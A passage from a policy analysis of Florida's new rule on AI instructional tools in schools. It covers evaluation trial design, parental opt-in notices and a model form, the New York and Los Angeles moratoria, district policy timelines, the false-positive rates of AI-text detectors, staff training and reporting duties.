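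| Method | Classes in each group | Pupils in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the grouping into classes (wrong) | 63 | 3,150 |
| Allow for classes, without earlier scores | 365 | 18,250 |
| Allow for classes and adjust for earlier scores | 88 | 4,400 |

The Khanmigo trial suggests that a careful design can do better. It had 51 to 53 grade groups, with 1,101 to 1,616 pupils each term. Judging by its margins of error, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations in a single term. It compared grades within the same school, which removed most of the differences between schools, so a district that assigns classes at random within each school might manage with 30 to 40 classes in each group. With ten classes in each group and the assumptions above, it could reliably detect a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly what good human tutoring achieves.

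Comparing pupils who used Gulfside with those who did not is easier, but the result can be biased because, under the school rule, the users are the children whose parents returned a form. Suppose those children start the term 0.5 standard deviations ahead of the others and would gain an extra 0.1 over the term anyway because their parents also check their homework. Even if Gulfside has no effect, its users will finish 0.6 ahead. Subtracting the earlier scores still leaves a difference of 0.1, which is the size of effect the district hoped to find. The comparison could instead understate Gulfside's effect if parents mostly opt in children who are struggling.

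Selection of this kind affected the Tennessee data too. Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, so Oreopoulos and Low's analysis included those who left. Among the pupils who remained, the Khanmigo group's starting scores were 0.088 standard deviations below the comparison group's, a gap about as large as the effect they were trying to measure. Vendors often introduce the opposite bias when they report that the pupils who used a product most gained most.

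One solution is to compare all pupils in the Gulfside classes, including those who did not use it, with all pupils in the other classes. This is unbiased but requires more classes. If 60% of parents opt in and Gulfside raises its users' scores by 0.1, the average gain across the class is 0.06, and the number of classes needed in each group rises from 88 to 245.

A better solution is to ask all the parents whether they want to opt in before anyone knows which classes will start first. The district then assigns classes at random and compares only the opted-in pupils in the two groups, because their parents made the same choice under the same conditions. With 15 opted-in pupils in each class, the district needs 105 classes in each group. The comparison classes can start using Gulfside the following term, so every family that opted in gets access.

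The district should write down its main outcome and method before it sees any results, so that nobody can later pick a measure that looks good. The plan for the Tennessee researchers' one-lesson experiment, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), names a primary outcome, but it is dated 9 April, a few days after the last test. Finishing the plan before the term starts would be safer. The district should also ask pupils in the comparison classes what AI they use at home. In a 2025 RAND survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students said they had used AI for school. The trial will therefore measure what Gulfside adds to the chatbots pupils already have, which is more useful for deciding whether to pay for it.

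If the result were a gain of 0.04, the plausible range would run from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.11. The district couldn't tell whether Gulfside works. It would have to base its decision on the cost and the usage logs, which would at least show whether pupils were asking the tutor questions or ignoring it.

Most Florida districts don't have 60 social studies classes to put into an experiment, let alone 210. Clause 10 requires only a review, so a small district can meet it with outside studies, usage logs and a test that pupils take without AI. It could also run a small trial and combine the results with those of other districts, much as *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* pooled small trials run by teachers. The lists of approved tools that every district must publish would show which neighbouring districts use the same product.

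## Notifying parents and obtaining their opt-in

The school rule lets districts decide how to collect parents' opt-ins, and their method will largely determine how many pupils use an approved tool.

### What the notice must contain

Approval of a tool for instructional use triggers the notice. Under the Florida Department of Education's September text, the notice must be in plain, non-technical language and give parents five things:

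1. The name of the application or platform.
2. The grades and subjects in which the school will use it.
3. How pupils will interact with it, including whether it gives automated feedback or instruction.
4. How to object to its content under section 1006.28(2)(a) of the Florida Statutes.
5. If pupils will use it directly, a way to opt a child in, with information about a non-AI alternative.

The fifth item applies only to direct use. If a teacher puts an approved chatbot on the classroom screen and types in the class's questions herself, parents must still get the notice, but she probably doesn't need their opt-ins.

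The rule implies, but does not expressly state, that a child may not use the tool without a parent's opt-in. The fifth item describes the alternative as being for children whose parents "do not opt them in", so a parent's failure to respond has to count as a refusal. A district would do well to state this in its policy.

The rule also does not specify how long an opt-in lasts, how a parent withdraws it or what happens when two parents disagree. A family that moves to the district in January will have missed a notice sent in August, so the school needs to send them one when they enrol. The notice does not have to mention the chat logs that parents can inspect.

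Read literally, the school rule requires even adult students at a district technical college to get a parent's permission to use an AI tool. SB 482 gave the choice to the parent of a "minor student", but the rule omits "minor" and defines a student as anyone in attendance. The department can't have intended to require parental permission for adults, and a district can reasonably let them decide for themselves.

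### Objecting to content

Parents have separate rights to opt in and to object. An opt-in covers one child, and a parent needs no reason to withhold it. A parent who objects is asking the district to stop using a material with other people's children too. The two are easy to confuse, and Waagmeester's August summary, for example, described a single process for parents to object to AI use and receive an alternative.

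Under the Florida Senate's *Duties of district school board, district school superintendent; and school principal* (2024), any parent or county resident may object to classroom material on the grounds that it is pornographic, depicts sexual conduct, doesn't suit pupils' needs and understanding, or is inappropriate for their age. Residents without a child in the schools may object to only one item a month. If the objection is that the material is pornographic or depicts sexual conduct, the school must remove it within five school days and keep it from pupils until the district decides. A parent who disagrees with the decision can ask the Commissioner of Education to appoint a special magistrate. The magistrate, an experienced lawyer, recommends an outcome to the State Board, and the district pays the cost.

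This process suits a book, which is the same for every reader. Because a chatbot writes something new for each pupil, a parent would probably have to attach a chat log. One sexually explicit answer, perhaps to a pupil who tried hard to get it, could then lead to the tool's removal from a whole school within a week, even for pupils whose parents had opted them in. It is unclear from the statute whether the "material" is the product or the conversation.

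The grounds for objecting also match poorly with the complaints parents are most likely to have. A parent who thinks an AI tutor is politically slanted or teaches fractions badly has no obvious ground for objecting, unless the tool is an instructional material that did not go through the district's public review, in which case wider criteria apply. The parent can still refuse to opt the child in.

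Districts must use the Department of Education's template for objections to classroom materials, so the notice can link to it. The statute places these duties on district school boards, so charter schools' notices need to make clear whose process parents should use.

### A comparable alternative

A child whose parent has not opted in must have an alternative that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access". The Florida Senate's bill required only a comparable activity without penalty, so a worksheet on the same topic would have been enough. Under the school rule, the worksheet has to teach about as well as the AI. However, the rule leaves out "without penalty", which a district should add to its own policy.

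A school cannot strictly meet the duty to offer a comparable alternative when the AI is much better, and it has little reason to pay for the AI when the alternative is just as good. Khanmigo's results in Tennessee suggest that schools will seldom have trouble finding a comparable alternative to AI maths tutors, since the same exercises would probably teach about as well with the chatbot switched off.

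Whether such software qualifies depends on the meaning of "non-artificial intelligence instructional tool". The phrase could mean a tool with no AI of any kind, or one that falls outside the rule's definition of an AI instructional tool. The second reading seems better because it applies the rule's own definition. It would allow practice software that selects questions without generating anything.

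"Access" presumably includes when and where a pupil can get help. A teacher who is free only at lunchtime isn't comparable to an AI tutor that works at nine in the evening, but a good workbook might be, because a pupil can take it home.

The July draft let parents set time limits, but the rule does not require that option. A parent who would accept 20 minutes a week therefore has to choose between unlimited use and none, unless the district offers a limit. The rule's requirements are minimums, so a district can offer one if the product can enforce it.

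### Opt-in and the other policies

Opt-in and opt-out, the choices in the Florida Senate's rival amendments, differ only in what happens to families who don't reply.

Another approach is to allow AI only under supervision. According to K-12 Dive, Los Angeles did this until September for pupils aged 13 and over, who could use approved tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship. Supervision protects children whether or not their parents sign the form, but it rules out using AI for homework, when pupils with nobody to ask may need help most.

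New York City has suspended most pupil use of generative AI for a year. The moratorium, which Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced on 2 September 2026, covers AI that pupils use themselves, from classes for two-year-olds through grade 8. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school pupils may take part in five pilots, supervised by a trained teacher. Pilot sessions are limited, with 15 minutes a week for Quill, a reading and writing program. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI.

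New York City's moratorium exempts assistive technology in a disabled pupil's official plan and the tools English learners need, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Florida's rule has no such exceptions. But a New York City parent can't opt a 12-year-old in to using an AI tutor in class.

In the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. This is a little too strong, since an AI tutor helped middle school pupils in Tennessee recover from mistakes in fewer attempts. But he is right that there is very little evidence of lasting gains at those ages.

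Hours later, Los Angeles went further, with a moratorium covering all its pupils on school devices for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the school board's committee on generative AI, told LAist that the decision surprised her but she largely agreed with it. The committee is due to propose a longer-term policy by next year.

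Both cities may find their restrictions hard to enforce. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, who doubts that a district can switch generative AI off, because it is now part of search engines, translation apps and design programs. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with Google's AI summaries, which they can hardly avoid seeing. Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads a group of parents wary of AI in schools, called this objection "a lazy argument" and said that restrictions push companies to remove their worst features. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University also saw a good case for turning off the most problematic features, but she preferred to let schools or communities decide rather than set a single rule for a huge district.

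| Policy | Whom it protects | Main cost | Who supports or has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Children whose parents refuse or don't reply | Willing families who don't reply lose access | Grall; Florida's State Board |
| Opt-out | Children whose parents refuse in time | Some children use AI against their parents' unspoken wishes | Leek; the Florida Senate |
| Supervised use only | Every pupil, while a teacher is watching | No help with homework | Los Angeles before September; New York's high school pilots |
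| New York moratorium | Pupils through grade 8 | Families who want the tools can't have them at school | Mamdani; Samuels |
| Los Angeles moratorium | All pupils, on school devices | Older pupils also lose supervised practice | Gonez, for the most part |

A Florida district could produce much the same result as New York by approving no tools below grade 9, since the school rule doesn't require it to approve any.

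### How many parents reply

Florida schools have until July 2027 to adopt their policies, so there is no data yet on how many parents return these notices. The closest evidence comes from researchers who need parents' permission to study pupils. They call opt-in "active" consent and opt-out "passive" consent.

Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite a review of 11 studies in which response rates were 30–60% with active consent and 90–100% with passive consent. A newer review, of 38 studies of mental health screening in schools, found rates of 55–58% with active consent and 90–96% with passive consent. In *The Feasibility of a Novel School Peer-Led Mentoring Model*, a project on teenage girls' physical activity, only 26% returned active consent in the first phase, and the researchers switched to passive consent.

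Koning and van der Rijst also followed 691 pupils at a Dutch secondary school that changed from passive to active consent between two surveys. Only 50.9% took part in the second. The true consent rate may have been slightly higher, because pupils aged 16 and over could decline for themselves. Parents answered through the school's online student system, which suggests that putting a form online won't by itself bring in replies.

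Earlier studies found that active consent tends to miss boys, older teenagers, ethnic minorities and pupils with low grades, and some found the same for children of single or less-educated parents. The Dutch school lost more girls than boys, along with older pupils and those whose parents had looser rules about alcohol. Koning and van der Rijst concluded that these pupils were not particularly at risk. Only the finding on age matches the earlier research, so high schools will probably have the lowest return rates.

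Most parents who don't reply are not refusing. Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023), in *Parents’ perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, cite an older study in which an unreturned form was about ten times more likely to mean consent than refusal. They also asked 156 parents, nearly all born in the Netherlands, how appropriate active and passive consent were for various kinds of research. Active consent was rated higher, averaging 5.31 out of 7 compared with 4.10 for passive consent, even though many parents don't return the forms it requires.

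All these figures come from research projects, which a family can ignore without affecting a child's lessons. A notice about schoolwork may get more replies but also more refusals, since AI is more contentious than a survey about exercise.

### A school with 1,000 pupils

Suppose a school has 40 classes of 25 students and wants every class to use the same AI tool. The table applies rates from the research, and the last row assumes that missing opt-ins are spread randomly across classes.

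| | Opt-in, poor return | Opt-in, typical return | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who may use the tool | 30% | 55% | 95% |
| Pupils who may use it | 300 | 550 | 950 |
| Pupils in an average class without it | 17 or 18 | 11 | 1 |
| Classes in which everyone may use it | 0 | 0 | About 11 |

If parents respond at a typical rate, 450 pupils can't use the tool. If none of their parents replied and the ten-to-one ratio holds, about 409 of those families would have agreed and 41 would have refused. Requiring opt-in protects the children of the 41 but also excludes the children of the 409. If AI is more divisive and the ratio is only three to one, the figures are roughly 340 and 110. Whether the protection justifies the exclusion depends on how much the tool helps and how much harm it might do, and neither is known for most tools.

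Every teacher in the school would have to run two versions of the lesson. If a class uses the tool twice a week for 36 weeks, and the alternative takes an extra 20 minutes to prepare each time, that adds 24 hours a year. Feedback could take much longer, because the AI comments on pupils' work immediately and a comparable alternative should offer similarly quick feedback. If the teacher spends two minutes per lesson on each of the 11 other pupils' work, that adds about 26 hours a year for one class, or 132 hours for a teacher with five classes.

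Some teachers will avoid this by giving everyone the alternative, so the district will have paid for a tool their classes don't use. Others will operate the tool themselves at the front of the room. A school that wants pupils to use it directly should look for a product whose exercises still work and are marked automatically when the generative features are off. An opt-out rule would reduce the work, but about 29 of the 40 classes would still have at least one pupil who needed the alternative.

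### Arguments over parental control

The school rule refers to the "primary right of parents to direct the upbringing and education of their children." On this view, parents know what their child is likely to confide in a chatbot and how much time the child already spends on screens, and a school shouldn't enrol the child by default in something with so little evidence behind it. A critic could reply that parents don't approve textbooks one at a time, and that they are partly guessing when they decide whether to opt in, because the required notice includes nothing about whether the tool works. A district can help parents decide by adding a sentence about the evidence to the notice.

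Unequal access is a serious objection to requiring parents to opt in, because the families who often don't respond include those whose children are already behind. But a child loses out only if the tool would have helped, and the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial harmed learning. The objection is stronger for translation apps, because a newly arrived pupil who can't use one loses the benefit immediately.

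Van Woudenberg and colleagues estimated that active consent costs about $28 extra per participant in 2022 prices. At that rate, 550 opt-ins would cost the school about $15,600. A school already collects many permissions, so it should be able to collect these for far less, especially if it asks about all its approved tools on one form. A blanket opt-in for "AI tools" would probably not comply, because the notice must name each tool.

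Some parents don't read the forms, which weakens the claim that opt-in gives them control. Opt-out has the same problem with a riskier result, because a child whose parents miss the form gets a chatbot instead of a workbook. Schools can get more replies. *Observational research with adolescents* notes that some researchers have achieved high rates of active consent, but only by using several strategies and involving principals, teachers, parents and pupils. A Florida school could put the question in its annual registration form and require a yes or a no before parents can submit it. This would keep the opt-in rule while leaving out far fewer families by accident.

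### Reactions since the vote

Commissioner Mack took questions about implementation the day after the vote. According to WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026), the department says districts will have to develop their own transparent policies. The department is also revising the state's computer science standards and its Digital Classrooms Plan, which will put more emphasis on instructional value, evidence and teacher training. WFTV suggested that the opt-in could cause problems when a tool becomes part of a class assignment.

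Saunders (2026) reported in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* that educators want more guidance. Before the vote, Andrew Spar of the Florida Education Association asked that parents be told about all potential uses of AI in a school, but the final rule requires no notice about tools that only staff use. Florida parents appear to have said little publicly about the opt-in since September.

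### A model notice

A district that doesn't want to wait for guidance could start from the notice below, written for Gulfside, the imaginary social studies tutor. The details about saved conversations, grades and changing one's mind go beyond the five required items. The "No" box lets the school distinguish parents who have refused from those it still needs to contact. Versions in Spanish and Haitian Creole would help reach families who may not understand the English one.

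> **May your child use an AI program in social studies?**
>
> Our school would like to use a computer program called Gulfside in social studies in grades 6 to 8.
>
> Students type questions and answers about their lessons. Gulfside uses artificial intelligence (AI) to write explanations and comment on their work. It is not a person, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Teachers decide all grades.
>
> **Your child will use Gulfside only if you say yes.** If you say no or do not reply, your child will study the same topics with a workbook, which can go home. The teacher will give your child written comments within two school days. Your choice will not affect your child's grade. You can change your mind at any time.
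>
> Gulfside saves each conversation for 60 days. You and school staff can read your child's conversations. To see them, contact [name and phone number].
>
> You have a separate right to object to Gulfside's content if you think it is unsuitable for students. The district may then limit or stop its use for other students as well. The form and instructions are at [web page].
>
> Student's name: ____________________
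>
> ☐ Yes, my child may use Gulfside.
>
> ☐ No, please give my child the workbook.
>
> Parent or guardian's signature and date: ____________________
>
> Please reply by [date].

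## Adopting and running a district policy

Parents can receive such a notice only after the school board has adopted a policy and someone has approved a tool under it. The Florida Department of Education's September text gives school boards and charter boards until 1 July 2027 to "adopt and implement" the AI amendment. A board that adopts its policy in the last week of June will have only days to implement it.

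### Working back from 1 July 2027

A school board must give at least 28 days' public notice before it adopts a policy. Chapter 120 lets boards publish the notice locally instead of in the state's register, but the 28-day minimum still applies. On 3 September 2024, Sarasota County's board considered advertising its first AI policy, according to Your Observer's *Expanding VPK programs set as a top priority for Sarasota schools*. It adopted the policy 28 days later, on 1 October, according to the history line of Sarasota County Schools' *4.24 Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use* (2024).

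The work before the notice takes much longer. *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use* (Washington, 2026) reports that the district's staff began drafting in 2025 and presented their plans to the board in November, and that the board voted on 15 April 2026. In Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, a team from across the district spent about a year on research and consultation before the board approved its policy in June 2025, according to Hillsborough County Public Schools. Florida's open-meetings law adds to the delay because two members of the same board can't discuss a draft in private and have to settle disagreements at a public workshop.

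Board votes can also be delayed. Orange County, which includes Orlando, held a workshop in May 2026 and planned to vote in June, according to WKMG's *How should Orange County’s schools allow AI usage?* (2026). The board did not vote until 28 July. A district that plans to vote in June 2027 will miss the state's deadline if its vote is delayed as long as Orange County's was.

The calendar below aims for a vote in May and assumes a board that meets on Tuesdays.

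| Date in 2027 | Task |
|---|---|
| By the end of January | List every AI tool that pupils can already reach |
| February | Write the draft; ask vendors for the documents the tool review needs |
| March | Hold a public workshop; start reviewing tools |
| 13 April | Board votes to advertise the policy |
| 20 April | Last day to publish the notice |
| 18 May | Public hearing and vote |
| 15 June | Reserve date for the vote |
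| June | Approve tools, sign contracts, publish the list, train principals and summer teachers |
| 1 July | Policy in force |
| July | Send parents notices and opt-in forms for 2027–28 |
| Early August | Train the remaining teachers before pupils return |
| 10 August | Earliest date Florida law allows classes to start |

The reserve date is 28 days after the May meeting. If the board changes the policy enough in May to require a new notice, it can advertise the new text at once and still vote in June. Districts with summer classes in July need opt-ins from those students' families first, so those families' forms should go out in June.

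**The inventory** comes first because many districts don't know what they have. Google made its Gemini chatbot available to school pupils of all ages in August 2026, and *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) described schools still deciding whether to allow it. Purchase records won't show features added free to software the district already licenses. The district will find more by checking login records and web-filter logs and giving teachers a short survey. It also needs to ask textbook publishers whether their products include chatbots, since Osceola County's approved tools include chatbots from a science programme and a social studies programme.

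The school rule does not exempt tools already in use, so a district that approved Khanmigo in 2025 should review it again under the new policy and send parents the notice.

The draft has to amend the district's internet safety policy, because the state's deadline applies to that policy. Most districts that have an AI policy keep it separate, as Sarasota County Schools did with its 2024 AI policy and *3.43 Internet Safety*. The simplest fix is to add a paragraph to the internet safety policy that makes the AI policy part of it, provided that the AI policy covers all fifteen requirements and the ban on companion features.

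Ohio told its districts to adopt AI policies by 1 July 2026 and gave them a model to start from, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*. Florida's Department of Education does not appear to have published an equivalent by early December. A model would help small districts most, because they have few lawyers and technology staff to write their own policies.

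### Charter schools

A charter school's own governing board must adopt the school's policy, so the district's vote does not cover the school. Chapter 120's procedure for school boards doesn't apply to charter boards, which can adopt a policy at a single public meeting if they give reasonable notice and follow the open-meetings law. But some charter boards meet only a few times a year, and one with no meeting between April and July in effect has an April deadline.

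A board that runs several schools can adopt one policy for all of them. It can also copy the district's policy, but it still has to approve its own tools, publish its own list and send its own report to the state. Its charter contract may add duties, so the board should check the contract before it votes.

### What districts have done

Few districts are new to AI. Miami-Dade, the state's largest, began giving Gemini to more than 100,000 high school pupils in 2025, the *New York Times* reported that year. If the district still offers it in July 2027 and 55% of parents return consent forms, the typical rate in research studies, about 45,000 of those pupils will lose access until a parent replies.

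The table draws on district documents and local reporting, mainly ClickOrlando's *AI in Central Florida classrooms* (2026) and Central Florida Public Media's *As students head back to school, districts grapple with new AI policies* (2026).

| District | Latest known policy action | Pupils' access |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Adopted July 2026 | Approved platforms, with a teacher's documented permission |
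| Brevard | Updated July 2026 | Research help and brainstorming, with a teacher's permission |
| Seminole | Revised January 2026 | Gemini, Microsoft Copilot Chat and NotebookLM |
| Osceola | Revised August 2024 | Eight named tools; Copilot Chat only from age 13 |
| Flagler | Updated May 2026 | Gemini, Khanmigo and others in grades 6–12 |
| Palm Beach | Adopted April 2026 | Teachers may limit or forbid AI on any assignment |
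| Broward | Board resolution, 2026 | Teacher-monitored tools in grades 6–12; none in K–5 |
| Sarasota | Adopted a new policy November 2026 | Not stated in local coverage |

ClickOrlando and Central Florida Public Media surveyed the same Central Florida districts within ten days of each other and disagreed about two of them. ClickOrlando reported that Sumter County had adopted an AI policy in 2024, while Central Florida Public Media reported that the county had no separate policy on generative AI. For Volusia County, Central Florida Public Media reported a policy and ClickOrlando reported none. Parents are unlikely to know more than reporters who asked, which is a good argument for the school rule's requirement that districts make their AI policies easy to find.

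Orange County collected about 20,000 survey responses from teachers and parents and held town halls with students. Its policy was in use by November, when WFTV's *Students face new AI rules at Central Florida schools* (2026) noted that the limits don't apply at home. In August the policy gave parents no way to opt out, so the district has to build a consent system without having run one before.

**Brevard County**'s policy is short but hard to interpret. Megan Wright, a board member, said there was "a lot of confusion in this policy". FOX 35 Orlando's *Brevard County Schools adopts A.I. policy, guidelines* reported that teachers need their principal's permission to use AI, but ClickOrlando reported that they may use approved tools at their own discretion.

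**Broward County** has had the most public dispute. A $1.2 million donation reportedly paid for MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers and pupils. In June a board member, Adam Cervera, asked the board to shelve all AI teaching platforms until the district completed a written review and the board approved safeguards, according to WFLA Orlando's *Broward School Board Considers Pausing AI-powered Educational Program* (2026). Nearly everyone who commented in writing supported him, and the comments that Broward County Public Schools (2026) published raised concerns about privacy, screen time, parental consent and the work of monitoring pupils' use. One person who commented on an earlier workshop couldn't see how a teacher would manage a class in which some parents had opted out (Broward County Public Schools, 2026), which will be the normal situation under the state's opt-in rule.

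Broward kept MagicSchool, regardless of the motion's outcome. By August, Broward County Public Schools' plan, *Broward Powered by AI* (2026), listed the product's rollout as complete and gave pupils no AI tools before grade 6. A district with that grade limit can skip the state's additional review for young children.

Seminole went more slowly, gathering data on the safety of AI programs for two years before running pilots that included grades 4 and 5. The district told the families involved. WFTV's *Educators face pushback over classroom AI use as grades drop* (2026) reported in November that Google now lets schools turn off its AI features and keep ordinary search, which removes the doubt over AI search answers.

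Smaller districts have also acted, though usually by buying a product. Jefferson County, near Tallahassee, approved a MagicSchool pilot in January 2026, to be followed by an annual subscription, according to CivicIQ, a site that lists public contracts. Pasco County wrote its guidebook before opening a program to students and had approved eight systems by then, according to Pineapple Report's *Pasco schools outline AI rules before unlocking program for students*.

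Since the state vote, Sarasota has adopted a new policy over students' objections. Board members said it brings the district into line with the state rules and called the guidelines a work in progress (Sheridan, *Sarasota students warn of harms of AI in schools*, 18 November 2026). The district's 2024 policy gave it a head start because it already mentioned district-level and school-level reports and parents' access to AI interactions.

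### Academic integrity

Clause 8 of the school rule requires a district's policy to address plagiarism, permitted classroom use and how teachers verify that pupils wrote their own work. Where appropriate, the policy must let pupils demonstrate mastery, including through drafts, reflections on how they used AI, and work without AI. The clause covers integrity "in the use of AI instructional tools", so read literally it doesn't apply to a pupil who gets ChatGPT to write an essay at home on a personal account, which is probably the most common form of AI cheating. A useful policy has to cover both instructional tools and personal accounts.

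Many conduct codes need updating to cover AI. *Disciplining AI Use* (Curran and Goo, 2025), the University of Florida analysis that the Miami Herald cited, examined 73 codes for 2024–25, from the 67 county districts and six special districts. Only 17 mentioned AI. None of the rural districts' codes did, compared with 41% of those from urban districts. All 17 allowed AI in some circumstances, and 16 set penalties for misuse. Across the codes, these ranged from telling parents to expulsion.

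A conduct code that doesn't mention AI can still support a penalty. Curran and Goo describe a Massachusetts case in which a student lost marks and got a Saturday detention for copying AI text that included invented citations. He argued that the handbook had no AI policy, but the court upheld the school's response under its existing rules. Students still deserve to know the rule beforehand, especially because the default varies so much between districts. Volusia lets students use a chatbot to brainstorm an essay unless the teacher forbids it, while Orange prohibits this unless the teacher has given documented permission.

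### How often detectors accuse the wrong pupil

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, often from how predictable the wording is, but people with a limited vocabulary also write predictably. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

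Detectors have improved since. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, almost never labeled medium or long human-written passages as AI. The open-source detector was too unreliable for any serious decision. The passages included news articles, product reviews and extracts from novels, but no schoolwork, so the study provides little evidence of how accurate the detectors would be for a 12-year-old who is still learning English. Turnitin, whose software many schools use, has reported a false-positive rate below 1% for documents it rates as more than a fifth AI-written.

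Pupils' reports also suggest that teachers wrongly flag some groups' work as AI-generated more often than others'. In a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, 20% of Black teenagers said this had happened to them, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. The survey couldn't verify these reports, and teachers' suspicions may have contributed to the flags as much as detection software did.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays contain forbidden AI writing, and the detector catches 80 of them. The 10% share is a guess, though Pew found that one teenager in ten does all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The number of wrongful accusations depends on how often the detector flags the 900 honest essays.

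| False-positive rate | Honest pupils flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 81 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 10% |
| 5% | 45 | 125 | 36% |

Even if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays, one accusation in ten would be false. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays involved cheating, the detector would catch 16 and accuse about 10 honest pupils, so nearly four in ten accusations would be false.

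The problem is worse if the detector makes more errors with some groups of pupils than with others. If English learners wrote 90 of the 900 honest essays, and the detector wrongly flagged 20% of theirs but 1% of everyone else's, it would accuse 18 English learners and eight other pupils. A tenth of the honest writers would receive about 70% of the false accusations. Because a pupil's style doesn't change much from week to week, many of those accused would be falsely accused again on the next assignment.

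The school rule doesn't address this, because detectors fall outside its definition of an AI instructional tool. Its requirements on accuracy and effectiveness therefore don't apply to them, even though a detector's result could get a child suspended. Districts have had to write their own limits. Orange forbids staff to discipline a pupil on a detector's result alone. They must first check the document's edit history, compare it with the pupil's earlier writing or talk to the pupil. Brevard lets teachers treat a result as a reason to ask questions but not as proof. Palm Beach has no rule specifically on detectors, but its ban on relying solely on AI for disciplinary decisions has the same effect, since a detector is usually an AI system.

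In the 1% example, a 15-minute check on each of the 89 flagged essays would take about 22 hours. If these checks cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged pupils, about one false accusation would remain instead of nine.

### Checking authorship without a detector

Drafts are the easiest evidence to collect. A document's edit history shows whether an essay was written over several evenings or pasted in all at once, although a determined pupil can retype a chatbot's answer, and a pupil who did the work may have written it in another program before pasting it in. Teachers should tell pupils at the start which program to use.

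An explanation of her own argument is harder for a pupil to fake, but questioning pupils takes time. Five minutes each for 125 pupils comes to more than ten hours per assignment, so a teacher might question a random fifth of them, which takes about two hours. The questions should be about the essay's content. A poor performance shouldn't count as proof either, because a pupil who is shy or new to English can understand her own essay and still explain it badly.

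Supervised writing avoids the accusation because the teacher watches the pupil write. It suits short pieces better than research papers, and pupils with disabilities still need their usual support. Pupils could reasonably research and draft at home, then write one section in class. The reflection on AI use that clause 8 mentions works only for pupils whose parents have opted in, so the others need a different task.

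### Staff training

Clause 9 requires districts to train teachers and administrators on AI's risks, limitations and safety, and on complying with the school rule and related law. It sets no minimum hours, deadline, test or refresher schedule, so a district could comply with a 20-minute video. It also doesn't specify whether teachers who never use AI have to attend, or whether teaching assistants and substitutes count as teachers.

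Some districts already do more. Palm Beach requires staff to complete an online course and acknowledge that they understand the proper use of district technology, and it plans yearly training for pupils. Osceola plans a compulsory introduction for all employees and is recruiting 20 to 30 "AI Fellows" to test uses of AI and report back in January 2027. Hillsborough County Public Schools says it held a summit that offered credentials to teachers and administrators. Lake County has trained thousands of teachers on MagicSchool since 2024 but is now moving to Gemini. Training tied to one product dates quickly, but teachers who know what needs a parent's opt-in can apply that knowledge to the next product.

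Teachers most need training on discipline. Curran and Goo cite a national survey of teachers in which 64% reported disciplinary cases over generative AI in 2023–24, but only 28% had received training on how to respond to suspected misuse. An hour spent on calculating how often accusations are likely to be false, with a practice conversation, would probably prevent more harm than another demonstration of lesson planning.

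### The public list and the state report

Clause 11 requires a public list of approved AI instructional tools that parents can easily find and that the district updates regularly. The list only has to name the tools, but it is more useful if it also gives each tool's grade levels, subjects, approval date and non-AI alternative, which the district already has from its notices to parents. Brevard plans a web portal that would go further than the rule by showing every AI application in use across the district, including those that only staff use.

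Districts and charter boards must also send the Florida Department of Education a report listing each tool's name, the grades and subjects in which it is used, its frequency of use and the duration of pupils' interaction with it. Districts don't have to report figures for individual pupils or teachers. The rule sets no date for the report. It also doesn't define frequency or duration, so unless the department issues a form, one district may count logins per month and another minutes per week.

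Averages can mislead even when everyone counts the same way. Suppose 300 pupils use Gulfside, the imaginary social studies tutor, for 36 weeks, and its logs show 10,800 sessions totalling 2,700 hours. That is an average of one 15-minute session per pupil per week. The totals would be the same if 60 pupils logged on four times a week and the other 240 about once every four weeks. A district that wants to know whether pupils use what it pays for should also record the median number of sessions per pupil.

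Reporting on small groups creates a privacy problem. If the district's only AI-assisted Latin class has one teacher and four pupils, a report by grade and subject effectively describes that teacher. Merging such groups before reporting would solve this. The district also needs its vendors to supply the figures, and that requirement is best written into the contract before signing.

### Money and the teachers' union

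Neither the amendment nor the Florida State Board of Education's cover sheet mentions money for districts. Software may be the smaller cost, since schools can often get Gemini and Copilot Chat with licences they already hold. The cost of staff time is harder to avoid. Hillsborough has more than 14,000 teachers, principals and other school leaders, according to a press release from MagicSchool (2026). At an assumed $40 an hour for pay and benefits, training them all for one hour would take $560,000 of working time. For a single district, that is over half the five-year threshold for legislative ratification. Arguably, though, this would add nothing to the wage bill, because districts already pay staff for training days and the hour would replace other training.

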